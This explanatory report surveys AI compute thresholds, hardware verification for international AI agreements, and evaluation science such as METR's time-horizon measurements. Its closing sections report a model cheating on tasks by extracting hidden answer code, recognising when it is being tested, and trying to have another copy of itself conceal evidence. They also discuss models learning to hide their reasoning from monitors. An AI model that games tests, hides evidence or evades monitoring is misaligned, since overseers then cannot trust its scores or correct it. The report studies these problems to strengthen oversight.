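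### What counts toward the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble gives only general guidance on what that includes. The JRC study proposes a fuller framework, although the study does not represent the Commission's position. Its basic rule is that computation counts if it directly changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the state of that model.

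AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second condition is needed. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The resulting positions were valuable mainly for training that program at that stage, so the framework includes the search in the count.

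Compute used to produce material that a developer could reuse for other models does not count. In the earlier case of the company that had an older model write training data, only the main run would count, and the company would stay under the American limit. But the preamble to the AI Act lists generating such synthetic data among the activities that improve a model before release, which suggests that it should count.

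Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and have practical reasons for their choice. A company may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best, so it is unclear how much computing each kept answer represents. A company that bought the same data from someone else might not know the figure.

The framework also leaves out failed experiments, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the finished model can do. But those experiments also used the chips. Inspectors who want to account for all of a data center's chip use have to include them, so they need a different total from the one a developer reports under the law.

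Developers would report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the final figure. The study's annex instead specifies the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. Techniques that together use less than 20% of the total would not need detailed records. Under that rule, a developer that actually used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might report 0.97 × 10^25 and stay below the EU's threshold. The study argues that this is acceptable because thresholds are only meant to separate models that differ by about a factor of ten.

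### Who checks the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find training runs that developers did not disclose. The finding rests on a small sample, since the American order no longer applies and the British arrangement is voluntary.

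The EU can demand documents on a model's design, training time and energy use, and check whether they fit the compute the developer declared. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a violation, but they concede that comparing documents cannot expose a developer that falsifies all of them consistently.

Cloud companies' usage records would be better evidence, but a developer can split a run between several providers. Some developers also have close ties to their provider or belong to the same company. EU officials would need help from other governments for the data centers outside Europe, which are about three-quarters of the total.

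Officials can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on standard tests, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. Epoch AI uses this method when little else is known about a model, but warns that compute and scores are less closely related across models with different data and training methods. A developer that declares its compute honestly but has a better training method may therefore appear to have underreported it.

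### The comparison with nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also compare declarations with measurements. For each part of a nuclear plant, they take the material present at the start of a period, add what arrived and subtract what left. They call the difference between this total and the amount measured at the end "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and then measures 515, 5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

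To judge whether such a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Some of the resemblance is deliberate. Baker and colleagues based their scheme on the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. They also explain why computing is better to count than the other ingredients of AI. High-end AI chips have relatively few other uses and fill large buildings, whereas datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, researchers can do other work, and electricity and water have many other uses. Nuclear material is similar to chips in that it has few uses and takes large plants to make.

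Nuclear inspectors also have trouble with measurement error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on accounting records alone in a plant of that size. Data center inspectors would have the same problem if they knew a center's utilization only to within a few percentage points.

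Plutonium is still there after inspectors have counted it, so they can measure the stock again when the figures look wrong. The IAEA does this even though it is slow and expensive. Computation leaves no material to measure. Inspectors can recount the chips, but to check what the chips did in the past, they depend on records made at the time or on repeating parts of the declared work.

A bigger difference is that the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kilograms, while the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that trend continued, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years,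 with a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24.

These figures are based on how well models predict text, and they may not hold for today's most advanced systems. Erben and colleagues write that experiments to measure efficiency at the frontier would be prohibitively expensive. They believe that the compute used for leading models, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, is rising faster than efficiency. That is consistent with the central estimate, which implies an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, but not with the fast end of the range, which implies more than five times a year.

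Better efficiency can justify either lowering or raising a threshold. Officials who want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger have to keep lowering the threshold, which will cover more and more models. If they want to examine only the leading models, they have to raise it as those models grow and accept that smaller models will later gain the same abilities without being examined.

Developers can also add capability in ways that a count of training compute misses or understates. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the size of several such gaps:

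- Fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore proposed that the United States count it above 15%.
- Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.
- Expanding an existing model instead of training a larger one from scratch saves between 20% and 76%.
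- Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on inference, for example by letting the model try a problem many times, can replace about 99% of the training compute.

The gap for inference is the hardest to close. By that estimate, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP might match the invented model on some tasks despite being far below every threshold. Each answer would cost at least a hundred times as much as usual, which would deter most businesses but might not deter someone who needed only a few answers, such as help with a weapon. None of the thresholds in Ansari's September survey covers inference.

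### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold is a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and that the EU can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Ansari, who is more critical, also considers thresholds useful for screening but insufficient on their own.

Within a single jurisdiction, training compute is a good way to choose which models to test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the figure is easy to report. Officials can then order capability tests for models above a compute threshold. If they misjudge a model near the threshold, they can correct the mistake later, provided they learn that the model exists.

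The reply is weaker for a treaty between rivals. One state cannot designate another's model for examination unless the treaty gives it that right, and it may never learn of a model the other side kept secret. The filter might then be the only check. In the example, inspectors' choice between 36% and 40% as the utilization figure determined whether they suspected an undeclared model. Compute accounting is already good enough to help a regulator decide which declared models to examine first, but not to assure a rival state that there are no undeclared ones.

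## Hardware verification

Hardware verification means checking claims about AI development through chips, devices attached to them, or data center inspections. It is meant to give rival states more assurance than compute accounting alone can provide. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested several components on a small scale, but no one had publicly demonstrated a complete system.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

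1. The declared work is what the operator says it is. If a company reports that it trained a certain model on certain data, inspectors check that this process really produced that model.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties. An operator can report a model honestly even though the model never passed a required safety test.
3. Known data centers did no large-scale work beyond what their operators declared.
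4. There are no hidden data centers, and no scattered collections of chips large enough to do the same job.

If all four claims are true, the operator cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A state that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim the inspectors check least well. If inspectors detect 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centers, they have about a 20% chance of catching a determined cheat.

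### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle confirm all four claims on its own. Three of the layers use hardware and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it observes | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The software, models and data that a chip handles | On sale in limited form, probably not secure against states | Inspectors must trust the chip's suppliers, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
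| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a data center | Ordinary taps are common; treaty versions exist as designs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Electricity use and other physical signals | Tested on individual chips | Small jobs can disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
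| Interviews with staff | What employees say when questioned | Could start with little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | States already do it | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip layer depends mainly on two features. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software, which can then log what the chip does. Confidential Computing lets two parties put secret data into a program that both have already read, and the hardware is supposed to release only the result. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break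 current versions.

Unlike the hardware, the layers that rely on people can start now. A large AI project needs many employees, and each of them could reveal a violation. These layers are much less useful for detecting something that a handful of people can do.

Several layers can be more likely to catch a violation than any one of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be seven in eight. But the failures of the taps and the sensors may well be related, because both are likely to need a secured computing cluster where inspectors can analyze the evidence. If nobody can build a cluster that rival states trust, both layers lose much of their value.

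### One check from start to finish

The undated working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* traces how a system intended for two rival states would check one customer's request to an AI model.

The operator first records what its servers did. To make the request repeatable, the record must include the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the record need not be large. The two states would still have to agree on what the record must contain and how long operators must keep the underlying data.

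A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable, capturing evidence that the operator cannot revise later. Baker and colleagues discuss taps on the links between chips. The draft places them on the links that connect a group of a few hundred chips to everything else, because those links carry much less data. This placement works when the chips are answering customers' requests, but training spreads one job over many more chips, so inspectors would have to draw a larger boundary or tap much faster connections.

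The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short string that is practically unique to that data but does not reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the operator later changed a batch, its hash would no longer match the one the inspectors hold.

The operator also has to be sure that the inspectors' tap sends out only hashes. The draft paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a glass splitter on the outgoing fiber, which gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can then compare that copy with hashes it calculates itself. Both states can inspect the glass, but neither has a good way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden circuit. According to the paper, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics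 that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe is still a design. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Part of the device must clean the unused fields and the timing of network traffic so that they cannot carry messages. The most advanced cleaner identified in the draft is a reprogrammed commercial switch, but a treaty would probably require a purpose-built cleaner. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is studying whether splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links inside data centers.

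Next, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This result does not depend on the total number of records, so the method remains practical in a busy data center. If only 0.01% of records are false, however, the same 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 32,000 to get back to 96%. In a data center with a billion records, 0.01% is still 100,000 false ones. Cankaya and colleagues do not specify in the draft how much undeclared work would matter, and without that threshold inspectors cannot decide how many records to check.

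The chosen data goes into a secured cluster inside the operator's own building, connected to the outside only by a few monitored links. The cluster contains at least three separate sets of computers, including one the operator trusts, one the inspectors trust, and one supplied by a third party. Each set reruns the request. The fast chips that do the heavy computation do not receive the expected result, so a chip rigged to cheat cannot simply return it.

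Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The draft's method avoids this by reconstructing the original order of addition, and has been demonstrated on Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. The software is a slow proof of concept, and the cluster is still a proposal.

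The computers then compare their results with the operator's record. The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match its hash. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cosmic rays, for example, occasionally change a bit in a computer's memory. A hash cannot show which explanation is correct, and the draft calls for an agreed procedure to settle the question but does not supply one.

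If the computation matches, software checks whether the model and its use comply with the agreement. A verdict leaves the building only if the three sets of computers agree on it. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes that the inspectors checked. Nuclear inspectors have similar devices, such as CIVET, which analyzes radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed, because the full measurement could reveal the warhead's design. But CIVET handles one kind of measurement, while the AI cluster would have to run large models and new inspection programs. The cluster would also hold some of a rival's most valuable secrets in readable form. The draft does not specify whether each data center should have its own cluster or several should share one.

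### What existed by the end of 2026

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) surveys methods for locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not training a large model, and confirming that a test result belongs to the right model. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of these methods needed years of research before they could be used. They were still optimistic, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data center can count the chips and install cameras.

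One of Scher and Thiergart's more practical ideas is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to customers, since text takes up little space, but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

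Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use. Programs that recognize training from patterns of chip use are also ready, as long as the customer cooperates. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, a tamper-resistant counter inside the chip that measures its operations still needs basic development. One design's thousands of tiny security circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip, so space is not the obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, such counters would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

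This delay helps explain why many researchers prefer devices that operators can add to existing chips. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered about 40 people in Berkeley for two days to plan verification for future AI agreements. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account, says that they mostly agreed on a first version of the system: devices outside the chips that operators can retrofit, plus a cluster that releases very little information. The account is undated, but the workshop probably took place in April 2026 or shortly before, because the account said a paper on network taps would appear within the month, and the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative listed the one by Cankaya and colleagues, at least one of whom attended, on 28 April. The agreement indicates where engineers were putting their effort, but it is weak evidence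 that the approach will work, because some participants were already building such devices.

A larger meeting followed on 17 May, when the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They held it alongside a major computer security conference, and it covered uses of verification beyond treaties. For example, a business that buys an AI service may want proof that it is getting the model it paid for.

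Experiments on sensors made the clearest progress. Ansari noted in April that researchers had not systematically tested whether programs could still recognize training when an operator tried to disguise it. Two 2026 studies, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, did so. Their programs identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy under ordinary conditions. Detection fell below 50% for some disguises the programs had not encountered before, but Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% by adding a test.

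In a preprint dated 24 November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) taught a program what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else, rather than teaching it to recognize forbidden training. Kimpson clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which occurred while the chip was idle.

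That result is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single alarm, and inspectors could reduce the number by ignoring alarms that do not appear on many chips at once. The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of the largest models. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

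The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. In one trial, Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal, but included them in the recordings used to set its alarm level. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could have discovered the mistake by running some training themselves, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training. This test does not catch every corrupted recording, so inspectors would also have to supervise the recordings closely.

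### Finding hidden data centers

None of these devices helps with a data center that inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy published in July, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on monitored data centers and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It also concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as smaller facilities become capable of dangerous work.

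Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the European Union's training-compute threshold in about a month, so a data center near the limit of satellite detection could train a model that the law covers.

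Other information fills some of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It had traced about 78% of the chips to their owners, though knowing the owner does not always reveal which building holds them. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, and a government with intelligence agencies could find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

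Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of searching for buildings. One company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at those few plants could register each new chip and follow it to a monitored data center. Hidden facilities would then be a problem mainly at the start of an agreement, when chips bought earlier might be anywhere, and the number of those chips grows each year without a registry.

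Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about data centers that inspectors already monitor. They consider that problem solvable because inspectors can have the power switched off if every other method fails. This is true technically, but they deliberately leave politics out of their analysis. A government that depends on a data center for its economy or military is unlikely to sign an agreement that relies on shutting it down.

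### The comparison with nuclear tests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions from a distance but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not results from seismology. The two countries also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

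The American government had already begun paying for better seismology. In 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research effort, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran one called Project Vela Uniform. ARPA paid university seismologists, recorded explosions set off for research, and financed a worldwide network of standard seismographs. The recordings gave scientists examples of known explosions to compare with earthquakes. Kimpson's recordings of known training runs serve the same purpose on a far smaller scale.

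There is little sign of an equivalent program for AI. Most of the work described above came from universities, nonprofits and fellowship programs, though the British institute's pilot was a government project. The account of the Berkeley workshop described the field as tiny and short of talent and money. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed research funding among the unsolved problems and named DARPA (formerly ARPA) as a possible source. Governments may be funding secret research, but it would give a rival state no reason to trust the resulting devices.

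Better science also did not settle the political question quickly, and no treaty banning all underground tests opened for signature until 1996. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 and finds a similar pattern. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons tended to have stronger verification, but with many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues attribute to politics. The strongest provisions were in agreements between the two superpowers, which had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. The scores depend partly on how the researchers weighted different kinds of inspection, but the weights alone are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

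Seismology also let American scientists study a Soviet nuclear test without entering the Soviet Union or learning how the bomb worked, because seismic waves cross borders. Heat and electricity use can help locate a data center from outside, but they reveal little about which model it trained. To find that out, inspectors need equipment inside the building, near the secrets its owner most wants to protect.

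### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

The War on the Rocks article argues that this need for access can defeat an agreement even when the technology works. Its example is a hypothetical treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed within its declared limit, inspectors might want to know how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power and which facilities do national security work.

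Better monitoring equipment may not help, according to the article, because software that gets better at detecting forbidden training also gets better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A rival can also store records now and analyze them later with better software. If the two countries respond by sharing less, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections. An agreement would need "filterability", the article's term for the inspected country's ability to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and confirm what the inspectors kept.

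Confidentiality-preserving methods are meant to meet that requirement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers one such scheme workable. It would combine simple verification devices in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked, where computers could re-run work without exposing it. The system of hashes and short verdicts follows the same principle. If it worked as designed, inspectors could check millions of requests without reading any of them. That would answer the objection for weights, training data and customers' messages.

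Hashing traffic would protect patterns of activity less well. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, inspectors could infer how busy a data center is from the number of hashes, and a long series of them could reveal when a company begins a major project. Batching and delaying the hashes would hide the exact timing, but probably not a change that lasts for months. Some such leakage may be acceptable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A leak of model weights would be much more serious, because the rival could copy them and the owner could never get them back. Even one such leak would be unacceptable to the country under inspection, whereas inspectors who miss one violation can still catch the next.

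For now, few of the methods that are ready to use also protect secrets. Inspectors could already visit data centers and interview employees, but they would learn a great deal unrelated to the agreement. A cluster that releases only a verdict on compliance would expose far less, but nobody has built one. This is a practical argument for funding the research before governments want a treaty. The War on the Rocks article does not refute that argument, and it says that whether monitoring can meet its standard against a hostile state is still conjecture.

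Even a working cluster would not entirely remove the problem, because a short verdict is enough only when the check succeeds. After an unexplained mismatch, inspectors would want more information, and the operator would have to reveal it to prove that a fault was the cause. The two states would have to agree in advance on how many such investigations each could demand per year. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number of that kind in 1963.

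## Evaluation science

A verification system can at best prove that a particular model passed a particular test. Evaluation science studies whether passing a given test means anything. In an evaluation, evaluators give a model set tasks under set conditions and score what it does. The conditions include the instructions, the tools available and the amount of computing the model may use. Officials who use compute thresholds to select models for closer examination need evaluations to examine those models.

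To make evaluation a science, evaluators would have to state what quantity a score measures and how large the error might be. Other evaluators would have to get roughly the same result when they repeated the work. Evaluators would also need evidence that the score predicts how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

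Evaluators who test capability try to get the model's best performance, because a poor result may only reflect bad instructions or the wrong tools. The score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the model can do. Propensity, or what the model tends to do, is harder to measure because it changes with the situation, and sometimes with the wording of a single instruction.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, focused on capability when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It thought that current models' limited capability did more than their propensities to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but expected propensities to matter more as models improve. Capability and propensity are hard to measure separately in practice, because a model's tendency to cheat will also distort its capability score.

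### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

The method starts by timing people on the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, for which METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files was a certain kind of program, took seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up software that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Most of the people were professionals in software, machine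 learning or computer security, with about five years' experience on average.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. METR uses the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average because a few people take far longer than the rest. METR also found that it predicts the models' results better.

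Each model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on the shortest tasks toward zero on the longest:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and the fit determines *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

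Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows why the slope matters. On the original tasks, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 50% horizon is almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times in earlier models. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by only about a third.

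OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the same tasks, but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. Putting both pairs of horizons into the formula gives these success rates:

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 43% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 30% |
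| 16 hours | 33% | 20% |

The OpenAI model is slightly ahead on tasks shorter than about 50 minutes and well behind on long ones. An employer who wants dependable help with small jobs would have little reason to prefer Opus 4.5, but the results at the bottom of the table would matter more to an official worried about an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success.

Some of the flatness may come from the method. METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 may therefore look less reliable on half-hour tasks partly because it did well on much longer ones. The curve also gives it a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is implausible for a model that often completes hour-long tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many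 more very short tasks to measure them.

A 50% success rate can also reflect a mix of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails, rather than even odds on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not show which group a particular two-hour task belongs to.

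### The size of the error

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* argued that there was not enough data for reliable conclusions. METR had already said that it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. It based that view on its experience with the model and on other tests, because its own set had too few long tasks to rule out the upper figure.

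In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others, so human timing data are scarcest for the tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models.

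The length of a task also depends on whom METR times. METR gave contractors a few repairs to its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a time horizon is closer to what a newcomer could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could.

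In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such errors. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models alike moves the trend up or down without changing its slope.

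That result covers errors in measuring how long people take, but METR's choice of tasks matters more. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. GPT-5's earlier margin of error was wide enough to include its new figure, but the GPT-4 version's new figure was slightly below its earlier margin.

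Horizons changed less when METR reran the original tasks with different software, the UK AI Security Institute's testing program Inspect. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The measurement is repeatable in the sense that the results agree within their margins of error, although METR did both sets of runs itself.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, question whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours,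 even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that a new set of longer tasks could also have ranges where difficulty barely changes with length or rises sharply.

### Cheating and broken tests

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

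- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. Its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models may well be right, but it relied on the long-term trend and on scores supplied by OpenAI rather than on METR's own measurement.

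An honest model of that strength would also have been hard to measure. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours and few take more than 16, so METR warns that any measured horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" weeks after METR introduced it.

A test can give wrong results even when the model is honest. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had introduced the set in 2024 after filtering out problems that were unclear or that a program could not check. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The proportion among the other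 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so two models with the same score may differ in ability. METR found similar faults when it enlarged its own task set. It removed 15 of the original tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

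### When the model recognizes the test

Some models can detect when they are being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good result. In a similar case, American regulators revealed in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes can show whether the model suspects a test. They are useful only as long as the model writes down what influences it, so METR praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its notes look better. Such training could teach it to hide its reasons.

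OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company. In one, it tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misbehavior, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

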